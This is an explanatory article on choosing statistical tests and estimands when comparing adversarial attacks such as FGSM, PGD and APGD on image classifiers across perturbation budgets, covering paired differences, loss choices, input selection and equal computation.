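# Statistical tests for comparing adversarial attacks across perturbation budgets

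## Attacks, budgets and paired data

An adversarial attack searches for a small change to an input that makes a machine-learning model do worse on that input. The model is usually an image classifier, and the change is often too small for a person to notice. The loss measures how badly the model does, and it grows as the model gives less probability to the right answer. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attack may make, measured by a rule called a norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, a budget of 8/255 allows each colour value in an image to move by up to 8 of its 255 steps. Under the ℓ2 norm, the budget limits the straight-line length of the change as a whole.

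People who build attacks or test defences regularly need to know whether one attack raises the loss more than another, and whether it does so at every budget or only at some. They run both attacks on the same few hundred or few thousand images and compare the average losses. Different images would give different averages, so the comparison needs a statistical test. Choosing a suitable test requires a little knowledge of optimisation, to understand what the loss under attack measures, and a little elementary statistics.

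### The problem an attack tries to solve

Write x for the input, y for its correct label, f for the model, L for the loss and δ for the change. An attack is an attempt to

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) treated the attacks then in use as attempts to solve the same problem, finding the perturbation δ within the budget that maximizes the loss. For a deep network, the loss as a function of δ has many separate peaks, and nobody has a quick way to find the highest. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls the exact worst case usually intractable, so evaluators have to approximate it.

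The loss an attack reaches is a lower bound on the true maximum, because the attack's δ is only one of the candidates within the budget. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. The gap can be very large. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) describe the usual attacks as defining a tractable surrogate for the true risk. They used gradient-free attacks to cut the accuracy of several then-recent defences to near zero.

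Two attacks can be compared without knowing the maximum loss. The paired difference is the loss under attack A minus the loss under attack B on the same image, model and budget. If the maximum for that image is M, and A and B fall short of it by a and b respectively, the difference is (M − a) − (M − b) = b − a, which does not depend on M. A positive average difference means that A comes closer to the maximum than B on average, but it does not show how far either attack is from the maximum.

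### Noise, FGSM, PGD and APGD

A toy case shows how the common methods differ. Suppose an input has a single feature, the budget is 1, and a change δ raises the loss by 1.2δ − δ². The best change is δ = 0.6, which raises the loss by 0.36.

Uniform random noise picks each coordinate of δ at random between −ε and ε and ignores the model. In the toy case it lowers the loss by a third on average, because the 1.2δ term averages to zero but the −δ² term does not. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explain in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that zero-mean noise has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed direction, so in many cases it has essentially no effect, and it can even reduce the loss. Noise is still useful as a minimum standard for other attacks. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying a few hundred thousand random samples on about a hundred inputs, because if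 random search finds adversarial examples that a more sophisticated attack missed, that attack needs improvement.

FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, comes from the same 2014 paper. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows for each coordinate which direction raises the loss, and moves every coordinate by the full ε in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

FGSM beats uniform noise by a wide margin in high dimensions. Take a linear model with 3,072 inputs (a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels), every weight of size 0.01, and a budget of 8/255. FGSM shifts the model's score by 0.0314 × 0.01 × 3,072, about 0.96, while uniform noise shifts it by zero on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.01. Logistic regression is also linear, so the best direction is the same everywhere and FGSM finds the true maximum in one step. *Robustness Within a Fairness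 Budget*, a 2026 preprint, shows this by reporting the same AUC (a measure of how well a classifier separates two classes) to four decimals for its logistic regression under FGSM and under the many-step PGD described next, at every attack strength. On a curved loss, one step can overshoot. In the toy case the slope at zero is positive, so FGSM jumps to δ = 1 and gains only 0.20 of the available 0.36. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than optimal.

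Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and projects the result back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. It is called descent because the usual formulation minimises the negative loss. With a step of 0.25 in the toy case, PGD moves from 0 to 0.25 to 0.5 to 0.75, where the slope is reversed, and then alternates between 0.5 and 0.75 indefinitely. The highest loss it reaches is 0.35.

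APGD, or Auto-PGD, adapts the step size to stop this bouncing. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, start with a step of 2ε and add a momentum term that carries over part of the previous move. At set checkpoints (after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 steps in a run of 100), the algorithm halves the step if fewer than 75% of the moves since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at an unchanged step size. After each halving, it resumes from the best point so far. In the toy case, ignoring momentum, one halving takes δ from 0.5 to 0.625.

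| Method in the toy case | δ reached | Rise in loss | Shortfall from 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise, on average | anywhere from −1 to 1 | −0.333 | 0.693 |
| FGSM | 1 | 0.200 | 0.160 |
| PGD, step 0.25, best point kept | 0.5 | 0.350 | 0.010 |
| PGD after one APGD-style halving | 0.625 | 0.3594 | 0.0006 |

The same kind of shortfall occurs on real networks. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is some evidence that PGD had reached the maximum loss, but all the runs could have stopped below it. Croce and Hein later attacked robust models from that same work with PGD plus momentum at seven step sizes and with APGD. On 1,000 test images, APGD reached a higher average loss for any number of iterations, while PGD levelled off at a lower loss at every step size. APGD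 is not guaranteed to reach the maximum either. In a wider test with the same loss function, it beat the best of six PGD variants on 32 of 43 models, and most of the models on which it did worse had defences that distort the gradient.

In practice, noise often does the least harm, FGSM more, and PGD the most. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026), a study of models that label what has changed between two images of the same place, found little harm from Gaussian noise and jitter, more but quite variable harm from FGSM, and the most from PGD and its close relative, iterative FGSM. However, FGSM can be stronger than PGD when attacks built on one model are used against another. *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026) built its attacks on a neural network and tested them on a different malware detector, a random forest. FGSM fooled the random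 forest more often than PGD at every budget, with a best rate of 52.89% against 45.19%. PGD maximises the loss of the model whose gradient it uses, which does not necessarily maximise another model's loss. Which attack is stronger therefore has to be measured for each model, budget and way of running the attack.

### Where chance comes in

FGSM returns the same answer for the same image every time if the model is fixed, but a significance test is still useful because most of the randomness comes from the choice of images. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating test items as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population, since people rarely want to know about those particular items. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example with no other randomness. Two models deterministically answer 100 true-or-false questions and score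 50 and 52. Chance in which questions were chosen shifts such a score by about 5, so a gap of 2 doesn't show which model is better.

Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021), in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, measured how much attack success rates depend on the choice of images. From 19,025 photographs that seven models all classified correctly, they drew 1,000 at random, recorded how often adversarial examples made on one model also fooled another, and repeated the draw 10,000 times. The highest and lowest success rates differed by up to 12.5 percentage points, which is about what ordinary sampling predicts. Near a success rate of 50%, 1,000 images give a standard error of 1.6 points, and the extremes of 10,000 draws should lie nearly eight standard errors apart. The error in a typical draw is far smaller than 12.5 points, but still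 large enough to reverse a close ranking if each attack is tested on its own set of images.

Two smaller sources of variation remain. PGD often begins from a random point inside the budget, and restarting it from another point may produce a different final loss. The tight clustering in the experiment with 100,000 starts suggests that this adds little variation compared with the choice of images, at least on those networks. The other source is training, since the same recipe run with a new random seed yields a different network. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) ran FGSM and PGD at budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 on models from five seeds, reported the mean and standard deviation over the seeds, and left formal testing for future work. That standard deviation measures variation from training but not from the choice of test images, because all the models were tested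 on the same images. Wang criticises language-model evaluations for the same omission. Many images are needed to support a claim about one trained network, and many networks are needed as well if the claim is about a training recipe.

### What a test reports

Suppose 1,000 images give a mean paired difference of 0.03 in favour of attack A, with a standard error of 0.014. The standard error is the typical distance between the mean of a sample this size and the mean of the whole population.

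The null hypothesis is the explanation that researchers use a test to try to rule out, here that the population average of the paired difference is zero. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. It is often mistaken for the probability that the null hypothesis is true. The observed difference lies 2.12 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of 0.034 under the normal approximation. This approximation is safe enough for 1,000 images unless a few losses are enormous. By convention, researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05.

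That figure comes from a two-sided test, which counts large differences in either direction as extreme. A one-sided test counts only differences in favour of A and gives 0.017. It is appropriate when the question had one direction before anyone saw the data. Picking the direction afterwards doubles the rate of false alarms.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, which here gives a range from about 0.002 to 0.058. If the experiment were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true average. The interval is more useful than the p-value alone because it shows that the advantage could be almost nothing or nearly twice the estimate.

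Power is the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis when a difference of a given size exists. If the true difference is 0.03, this experiment has a power of about 56%, so it would miss the difference nearly half the time. A non-significant result from such an experiment is weak evidence that two attacks are equal.

### Why the same images matter so much

The standard error of 0.014 depends on having run both attacks on the same images. For any two quantities A and B,

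Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2·Cov(A, B),

where the variance is the square of the standard deviation and the covariance measures how far the two rise and fall together. With different images for each attack, the covariance is zero. With the same images it is usually large and positive, and the formula subtracts it twice.

If each attack's loss has a standard deviation of 1 across images and the two losses have a correlation of 0.9, the variance of the paired difference is 1 + 1 − 1.8 = 0.2. Over 1,000 images, the standard error of the mean difference is √(0.2/1,000) = 0.014. If each attack were instead run on a separate set of 1,000 images, the variance would be 2 and the standard error 0.045. The p-value for the observed difference of 0.03 would rise from 0.034 to 0.50, and the power to detect a true difference of that size would fall from 56% to 10%. An unpaired test would need 10,000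 images for each attack to match the paired test's precision.

With equal variances, pairing has the same effect as multiplying the number of images by 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the paired results. This factor is 2 at a correlation of 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. Miller gives a worked example with a correlation of 0.5 in which the variance falls by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9, but his own formula gives 1/12, a fall of one half. The correlation of 0.9 is an assumption here, and an analyst would need to compute the real one. Wang finds a smaller gain in language-model tests. On a coding test of 164 problems, a typical pair of models must differ by 11 points to reach significance unpaired and by 8 points paired.

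The results of different attacks are probably highly correlated, because some images are easy to attack. Ozbulak and colleagues found that about half of their images changed class for at least one model under plain noise or a change of contrast. They also found that an image's adversarial versions tended to fool other models more often when the model was less certain about the unmodified image, as measured by the ratio of its second-highest class probability to its highest. The correlation was 0.58 for PGD, 0.57 for the Carlini and Wagner attack and 0.42 for a version of iterative FGSM with momentum.

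Some recent papers use the pairing in their data. *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) ran its new attack and every baseline on the same correctly classified examples and analysed success and failure as pairs. Its attack was ahead in all 30 comparisons, and every confidence interval excluded zero. *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* reports both an unpaired and a paired t-test, with t-statistics of 4.92 and 5.23, but it ran both on success rates, apparently one for each attack at each budget. Each rate is an average over files, so neither test can account for the same files being hard for both attacks. The covariance across inputs can be computed only from the individual results, not from the two averages and their standard deviations.

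## Deciding what to measure

Before running a test, researchers have to choose the estimand, the exact quantity they want to estimate, because "a dataset does not determine its own estimand" (*The Statistical Compass*, 2026). Attack A may be stronger than attack B on one set of images but not on another, or stronger by average loss but not by the number of images the model gets wrong.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses an example from jailbreaking, which means writing prompts that make a language model comply with requests it should refuse. Suppose one method succeeds in 65% of attempts and another in 40%. The first method indisputably did better in those attempts. Saying that it would also succeed more often on new prompts is an inference, which a statistical test can support. Calling it superior also requires an argument that the success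 rate captures what "superior" means.

The two quantities also have to be comparable. Comparing attack A at a budget of 8/255 with attack B at 4/255 is a mistake, like comparing a new drug's two-year survival rate with the old drug's three-year rate. A larger sample does not fix either comparison.

### From a claim to an estimand

Clinical researchers have a checklist for deciding what to measure. *Estimand framework and intercurrent events handling for clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (2025) explains that the international guideline ICH E9(R1) defines an estimand by its population, treatments, outcome, summary over the population, and handling of intercurrent events, which are things that happen during the trial and interfere with the outcome, such as a patient switching drugs.

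The list applies to attacks almost unchanged. The population is the kind of input the claim is about. The treatments are the two attacks with all their settings, run against a specified model at a specified budget. The outcome is a loss, or whether the attack succeeded. The closest equivalent to an intercurrent event is an attack that returns an image outside the budget, and the researcher has to decide how to count it. The summary may be a mean, a median or a proportion.

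The guideline's definition refers to what would happen to the same patients under each treatment. In most trials each patient gets only one treatment, so nobody sees the other outcome, but an evaluator can run both attacks on the same image and see both outcomes.

A complete estimand might be the mean difference in cross-entropy between attacks A and B (A minus B) against one particular network at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, over photographs like those in the test set that the network classifies correctly. Changing any part of this definition can change which attack is stronger. For example, A may be stronger than B at 2/255 but weaker at 16/255, so researchers must specify a budget or a rule for combining budgets (discussed in a later section) before they can say which attack is stronger. If the claim covers several networks, they must also decide whether to weight each network equally.

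### Mean, median or share

Suppose attacks A and B are run on the same ten images. A's loss is 0.1 below B's on nine of them and 5 above on the tenth. The mean difference (A minus B) is (5 − 0.9)/10 = +0.41, which favors A, but the median difference is −0.1, which favors B. The mean shows which attack causes more loss in total, while the median shows what happens on a typical image.

The mean here depends on how common images like the tenth are. A stays ahead as long as they make up more than about 2% of the population (0.1/5.1). A sample of ten gives very little evidence about whether the true share is 1% or 10%, so the estimate of the mean is unreliable, even though the mean is a good estimand.

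Comparing success rates can give yet another result. Suppose the model chooses between two classes, so that it answers wrongly once the cross-entropy passes ln 2, about 0.69. Suppose also that A reaches 0.64 and B reaches 0.74 on each of the nine images, while A reaches 9.6 and B reaches 4.6 on the tenth. The differences are the same as before, but B fools the model on all ten images and A only on the tenth. A's large win on that image doesn't give it an extra success over B, because B's attack already lowers the probability of the right class to 1%, and A's only lowers it further, to under 0.01%.

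Which summary to use depends on what the comparison is for. Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs, minimises the average loss under attack, so the mean is a reasonable summary when choosing an attack for that purpose. Counting wrong answers is better for finding out how often an attack makes the model answer incorrectly. The median is useful when a few extreme images would otherwise decide the result, but it can hide a real advantage on a minority of images.

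The difference between two means always equals the mean of the paired differences, but the difference between two medians need not equal the median of the paired differences. If A's losses on three images are 1, 4 and 6, and B's are 2, 5 and 0, the medians are 4 and 2, which puts A ahead by 2. The paired differences are −1, −1 and +6, and their median is −1, which puts B ahead. A paper that reports "the difference in medians" should state which of the two it computed.

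### What each loss measures

A classifier gives each class a score, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. Cross-entropy turns the logits into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the right class's probability. The margin loss, which Carlini and Wagner introduced, is the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the right class's logit. The difference-of-logits ratio (DLR), from Croce and Hein, divides that margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. Binary success is 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 otherwise.

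The table shows all four applied to a three-class model. The logits in the last two rows are ten times those in the first two, which leaves the model's answers unchanged.

| Logits, right class first | Answer | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 0 | right | 0.35 | −1 | −0.33 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 0 | wrong | 2.17 | 2 | 0.67 | 1 |
| −3, 3, 0 | wrong | 6.05 | 6 | 1.00 | 1 |
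| 30, 20, 0 | right | 0.00005 | −10 | −0.33 | 0 |
| 10, 30, 0 | wrong | 20.00 | 20 | 0.67 | 1 |

Cross-entropy has no upper limit and keeps growing after the model has misclassified an image, as the second and third rows show. A few images with very large losses can therefore dominate an average. Also, no single cross-entropy value separates right answers from wrong ones. With ten classes, a value below 0.69 guarantees a right answer and one above 2.30 guarantees a wrong one, but the answer can be right or wrong for values in between.

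This upper tail is specific to untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong answer. A targeted attack aims at one chosen wrong class and lowers the cross-entropy for that class, which cannot fall below zero. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues, 2020) shows that the gradient of this loss approaches zero once the model confidently predicts the target class, while a loss built directly on the logits still provides a gradient to follow.

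The margin loss is positive exactly when the answer is wrong, which makes it easier to interpret. However, it has no upper limit, and multiplying all the logits by ten multiplies it by ten, so an average over several models would give the most weight to the model with the largest logits. Cross-entropy has a related problem, since the same change of answer adds 1.8 to it in the first pair of rows and 20 in the last.

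DLR does not change when the logits are rescaled or all shifted by the same amount. It stays between −1 and 0 when the prediction is correct and is positive only when it is wrong. It needs at least three classes. With four or more, it can still become very large after an error if the top three logits are nearly equal and the correct class's logit is far below them. Binary success avoids these scale problems, but it does not distinguish an attack that nearly succeeds from one that fails completely. A later section covers the tests for binary success.

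### One outcome for both attacks

Researchers can score an attack on a different loss from the one it maximises. If attack A maximises cross-entropy and attack B maximises the margin, scoring both on cross-entropy gives A an advantage unrelated to how well it searches.

Suppose the budget allows only two changes to an image. The first gives logits of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9, with the right class first. The second gives 1.0, 1.1 and −2.0. The first change has the higher cross-entropy, 1.03 against 0.77, because the two wrong classes together take most of the probability, but the model still answers correctly. The second has the higher margin loss, +0.1 against −0.1, and the model answers wrongly. If attack A maximizes cross-entropy and attack B maximizes margin loss, each scores higher than the other on its own measure, but only B fools the model.

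The same thing can happen with a simple linear classifier. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023) gives an example with two features, three classes, an input at (0, −1) and a budget of 0.8. Maximising cross-entropy moves the input straight up and leaves the answer correct, while maximising the margin moves it diagonally and produces an error. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the example. Both attacks fully maximise their objectives, so more steps or restarts would not help the cross-entropy attack.

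On real networks, the choice of loss can matter more than the choice of search method. Croce and Hein repeated their comparison of PGD and APGD on 43 models trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks, using the margin loss and DLR. They scored every run on robust accuracy, the share of test images the model still classifies correctly. With cross-entropy, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the best fixed-step version of PGD and 54.00% under APGD. With DLR, it was 50.47% and 48.53%. Changing the search method lowered accuracy by one or two points, and changing the loss by four or five. On models trained to resist ℓ2 attacks, the choice of loss made little difference. Comparing APGD on DLR with PGD on cross-entropy would combine the two effects, and most of the gap would probably come from the loss.

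The remedy is to choose one outcome for both attacks before seeing any results. Robust accuracy is a common choice. Al-Najjar and Jelasity used it in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (2026) to compare versions of APGD that maximise cross-entropy, DLR, or first one and then the other. On one CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy at 8/255 was 70.28% with cross-entropy, 68.23% with DLR, and 67.67% with cross-entropy followed by DLR. Either loss would have been a poor measure for comparing these versions, since each would have favoured a different one.

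Binary success also slightly favours some attacks. The margin loss and DLR cross zero exactly where the model's predicted class changes, so attacks that use them aim at success more directly. If the researcher cares about success, this is a real advantage and the comparison should show it. If the researcher only wants to know which search method works better, both attacks should maximise the same loss, which is then also a fair outcome to measure.

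Success can also depend on how an attack chooses among its own attempts. In one experiment in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) ran APGD up to five times per image and kept the attempt with the highest cross-entropy. They note that this differs from counting an image as fooled if any attempt fooled the model. In the example with two possible changes, if one attempt found the first change and another found the second, the attack would keep the first and record a failure, even though the second fooled the model.

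### Which inputs to keep

Many papers attack only the images that the model classifies correctly before the attack, because if the model already gets an image wrong, the error can't be attributed to the attack. Whether an image qualifies depends only on the model and the clean image, so both attacks are tested on the same images and the comparison stays paired.

Testing attacks only on images that the model classifies correctly makes the population depend on the model. Shirian and colleagues used one set of correctly classified images for every attack on a given model and dataset. From the same 1,000 ImageNet images, this left 766 for one network and 800 for another. Attacks on the same network can still be compared with each other, but success rates on the two networks describe slightly different sets of images.

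The choice of denominator also affects the size of the difference between attacks. On the CIFAR-10 network above, which classifies 92.44% of clean images correctly, cross-entropy and DLR differ by 2.05 points of robust accuracy. Their success rates among correctly classified images are 24.0% and 26.2%, a difference of 2.2 points.

In *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024) selected their inputs more heavily. They ran seven attacks on models that make predictions from tables of data, such as patient records. Some of the attacks query the target model repeatedly, and others fool a substitute model and then transfer the result to the target. They kept only the records that both the target and the substitute classified correctly, then drew equal numbers from each class. In their intensive-care data, about 9%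 of patients died, but half the records in the attack set came from patients who died. Attacks can still be compared in pairs on the same records, but an average over the set describes a population in which death is about five times as common as in the original data.

Keeping only each attack's own successes does far more damage. In this example with two classes, B reaches a higher loss than A on every image:

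| Image | Loss under A | Loss under B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.5 (fails) | 2 |
| 4 | 0.5 (fails) | 2 |
| Mean over all images | 2.75 | 4 |
| Mean over own successes | 5 | 4 |

Averaging each attack's loss over only its own successes makes A appear stronger by 1, because A's average excludes the difficult images where it failed, while B's includes its narrow successes on them. The two averages now cover different images, so we can no longer compare the attacks image by image. This restriction to successes is unnecessary, since a failed attack still has a loss.

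Restricting the analysis to successful examples is more tempting for measures such as the size of the change needed to fool a model, which has no obvious value if the attack never succeeds. Itzhakev and colleagues did this because they reasoned that failed attacks pose no real threat to users. Each attack then had its own set of successes, so they compared attacks with tests for independent samples, using the Mann–Whitney U test for sizes and two-sample z-tests for proportions. They used paired tests only to compare two detection methods on the same adversarial examples.

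The samples were not really independent, however. On the Twitter data, one query attack fooled the gradient-boosting model on all 182 inputs, and the most successful transfer attack fooled it on 156 (85.7%). All 156 of those inputs were in both groups, so a paired comparison was possible there. The argument for independent samples is even weaker for the overall success rate, which was calculated over the whole shared attack set but also tested with an independent z-test. That test loses any precision that pairing would have added. The only differences it failed to detect were among the transfer attacks, where some success rates were close and extra precision would have been most useful.

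Shirian and colleagues also condition on success in places, but they keep the pairs and state the restriction. Their ℓ1 budget limits the total change to an image, and they tested how well attacks still work when the change to any one colour value is also capped. For each image on which a capped attack succeeded, they reran the uncapped attack with a budget equal to the total change the capped one made. They describe the rerun's success rate as a diagnostic for those images, not a rate for the dataset.

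On one ImageNet network, uncapped APGD had a reported success rate of 89.03% on all correctly classified images. When it was rerun on only the images that the capped attack had fooled, it succeeded on 96.95%, even though its budget was never larger and was sometimes smaller. Those images were easier than average, so reading 96.95% as the attack's general success rate would overstate it by about eight points.

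For measures of how different the attacked image looks, they compared the two versions on images where both succeeded. This keeps the pairs and measures both versions on the same population, but the result applies only to those images. They also note that the difference between two medians need not equal the median of the paired differences. For one attack, the median of a visual-difference score, computed separately for each version, was 0.0016 lower under the cap, while the median paired fall on the shared successes was 0.0012.

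Comparing two attacks only on images where both succeed is a poor way to decide which is stronger, because it excludes every image on which only one succeeds. In the experiment with five runs per image, the capped and uncapped versions of APGD both succeeded on 643 of 700 images. Only the capped version succeeded on 18, only the uncapped version succeeded on 4, and neither succeeded on 35. Both versions have a 100% success rate on the 643 shared successes, so the whole difference between them comes from the 22 images on which only one succeeded.

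## Running both attacks on equal terms

The paired difference shows which attack is stronger only if the two runs are otherwise identical. They often also differ in the number of steps, the number of restarts or the perturbation budget, and any of these can change the result more than the choice of attack does. A significance test can't detect this problem, and adding images makes the biased estimate more precise without reducing the bias.

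### Same model, same images, same limits

Both attacks should use the same saved model (checkpoint), images and numerical precision, with random layers such as dropout switched off. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) attacked classifiers that decide whether a bubble on a ballot is marked. They traced some failed attacks to rounding in 32-bit arithmetic, and warned that the less precise number format PyTorch uses by default on some Nvidia hardware can make these failures more common.

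Both attacks have to apply the budget on the same colour scale. Many image pipelines divide each colour channel by its standard deviation, about 0.225 for ImageNet, before the model receives it. An attack that applies a budget of 8/255 after this division changes the original colours by at most 1.8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, instead of 8. Both attacks also have to clip colour values to the range 0 to 255. With clipping, a pixel at 250 can rise by only 5 steps whatever the budget, so an attack that doesn't clip can make larger changes in the brightest and darkest parts of an image.

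Measuring the change from the saved images is safer than trusting the budget setting. *ARMOR++* (Korgialas, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack on deepfake detectors in which language models plan and combine five simpler methods. The baselines ran at 8/255, but ARMOR++ can raise its own budget in steps of 2/255 when it stalls, and its final selection accepts any image within 16/255. It fooled one detector on 44.3% of images, compared with 19.6% for an ensemble attack based on PGD. Without the module that relaxes the budget and allows more visible changes, ARMOR++ still succeeded on 37.4%, so the relaxed limits don't explain the whole gap. Even so, a comparison at 8/255 should count any larger change as a failure or allow every attack 16/255.

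The log can also show that an attack left part of its budget unused. *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?* (Rossolini, 2026) ran PGD under the ℓ2 norm with steps of 0.25. Five such steps cover at most 1.25, so a run that starts at the original image can't reach the edge of a budget of 2.0. On ViT-B, a transformer image classifier, raising the budget from 1.0 to 2.0 increased the success rate of five-step PGD only from 55.0% to 55.5%. MI-FGSM, a version of iterative FGSM with momentum, took steps proportional to the budget, and its success rate rose from 62.1% to 77.2%.

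Researchers should tune the step size and other settings equally carefully for both attacks. Carlini and colleagues warn that these settings can change success rates by an order of magnitude, and that the defaults were tuned on older models. If a researcher tunes a new attack but leaves the old one at its defaults, the comparison partly measures the tuning. Researchers should try the same number of settings for each attack and choose between them using images kept out of the final comparison. If they choose settings on the test images, the best setting's score will be partly due to luck.

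### Equal computation

Attacks spend most of their time on forward passes, which compute the model's output, and on gradients, which need a forward and a backward pass. Rossolini's results for ViT-B at an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 show how much the number of gradients matters:

| Attack | Gradients per image | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 40.4% |
| PGD, 5 steps | 5 | 55.0% |
| MI-FGSM | 10 | 62.1% |
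| PGD, 20 steps | 20 | 86.6% |
| Directional noisy attack | 100 | 54.4% |

MI-FGSM beats PGD with five steps and loses to PGD with twenty, so a paper could report either ranking by choosing the number of steps. But more computation does not always help. Rossolini's directional noisy attack averages ten gradients at each of its ten steps, but it looks for directions in which many nearby changes also fool the model, and Rossolini does not present it as a replacement for the strongest attacks.

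The differences can be much larger. Korgialas and colleagues list about 13,400 forward passes per image for ARMOR++, about 5,000 for the PGD ensemble and 300 for MI-FGSM. They say that they do not claim equal computation, and that the ARMOR++ figure excludes the passes used to mix its five methods and the computation needed to run the language models. Their results support the claim that the whole system fools more detectors, but not that it makes better use of each pass.

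The simplest remedy is to fix the total number of gradients and forward passes, record the two separately, and let each attack divide them between steps and restarts. Plotting the loss against the number of gradients is better, because it shows whether the ranking changes with more computation. The plot should extend well beyond the usual setting, since, as Carlini and colleagues point out, few realistic attackers could run 100 iterations but not 1,000. If the outcome is the loss, both attacks should also run to the end, because an attack that stops as soon as the model makes a mistake will record a lower loss than one that continues.

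### The best of ten against a single run

Suppose attacks A and B are the same program, and the loss it reaches on an image varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the variation is normal, the best of ten runs is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Giving A ten restarts and B one would put A ahead by about 0.031, although the two are identical. That is about the same as the 0.03 difference that was significant in the earlier example with 1,000 images. With 10,000 images, the false advantage would be even more statistically significant.

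Repeated runs have a greater effect on success rates. If a single run fools the model on an image with probability 0.3, at least one of ten independent runs does so with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.97.

Giving both attacks the same number of restarts removes this bias, but which attack does better can still depend on that number. Suppose A reaches an average loss of 2.00 on an image with a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs, and B reaches 1.95 with a standard deviation of 0.10. A is better on average in a single run. With ten restarts each, the expected best loss is 2.08 for A and 2.10 for B, because the more variable attack gains more from repetition. The number of restarts is therefore part of the estimand. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier work in which at least ten random starting points were effective.

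Restarting FGSM from the original image produces the same adversarial example each time. To compare FGSM with ten restarts of PGD, researchers can start each FGSM run from a random point, or report the difference in computation as part of the result.

### The best random draw against the average one

The same choice arises when the baseline is random noise. Rossolini compared attacks on a ResNet-50 with random changes of the same ℓ∞ size, and counted an image as broken if any of 700,000 random changes fooled the model. Even with that many tries, random search broke substantially fewer images than the attacks, and it came close only at large budgets.

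Rossolini also defines a "perturbation risk", the probability that a single random change fools the model. This describes the average draw, and it can differ enormously from the best of 700,000:

| Chance that one draw fools the model | Chance that at least one of 700,000 does |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 0.7% |
| 1 in 10 million | 6.8% |
| 1 in a million | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% |

An image that survives 99,999 of every 100,000 random draws is almost perfectly safe when judged by the average draw, but almost certainly broken when judged by the best of 700,000. The average draw is the right measure of the risk from accidental noise, while the best draw is the right one for testing whether following the gradient finds errors that blind search misses. Comparing the best of an attack's ten restarts with the average random draw would mix the benefit of selecting the best result with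 the benefit of following the gradient.

For a fair comparison, random search should get about as much computation as the attack. Rossolini gave it far more, with 700,000 forward passes compared with 20 gradients for the longer version of PGD. Random search still did worse, which makes the attacks' advantage more convincing. If it had done better, the result would have been hard to interpret.

The size of the noise is a bigger concern. For ℓ∞ budgets, Rossolini's formula draws normally distributed noise and rescales it until the largest coordinate equals ε. An ImageNet image has about 150,000 coordinates, and the largest of that many normal draws is typically about 4.6 standard deviations from zero. A typical coordinate therefore moves by only about a fifth of the budget, while FGSM moves every coordinate by the full budget. Rossolini notes that the formula samples uniformly only under ℓ2.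 If the search with 700,000 draws used the same formula, part of its shortfall comes from weaker noise. Logging the ℓ2 norm of the noise alongside its ℓ∞ norm would show this.

Averaging over draws can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. On the VGG-16 network at 8/255, PGD fooled the model on 100% of images with 5 steps and on 99.9% with 20, while FGSM fooled it on 96.2%. Rossolini then drew random changes tilted slightly towards the direction each attack had found. These fooled the model 18.6% of the time around FGSM's directions but 3.6% around those from 20-step PGD, so the errors PGD finds are more isolated.

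### Checking that each attack works

An attack with a bug or a bad step size will lose to almost any other attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend several checks for people testing defences, and these apply equally to both attacks in a comparison.

An iterative attack should do better than a one-step attack on the same model. If it doesn't, plotting the loss at each step for a single image often shows why. A loss that keeps jumping up and down suggests the steps are too large. This check does not apply when the attacks are built on one model and scored on another, as in the malware study where FGSM beat PGD.

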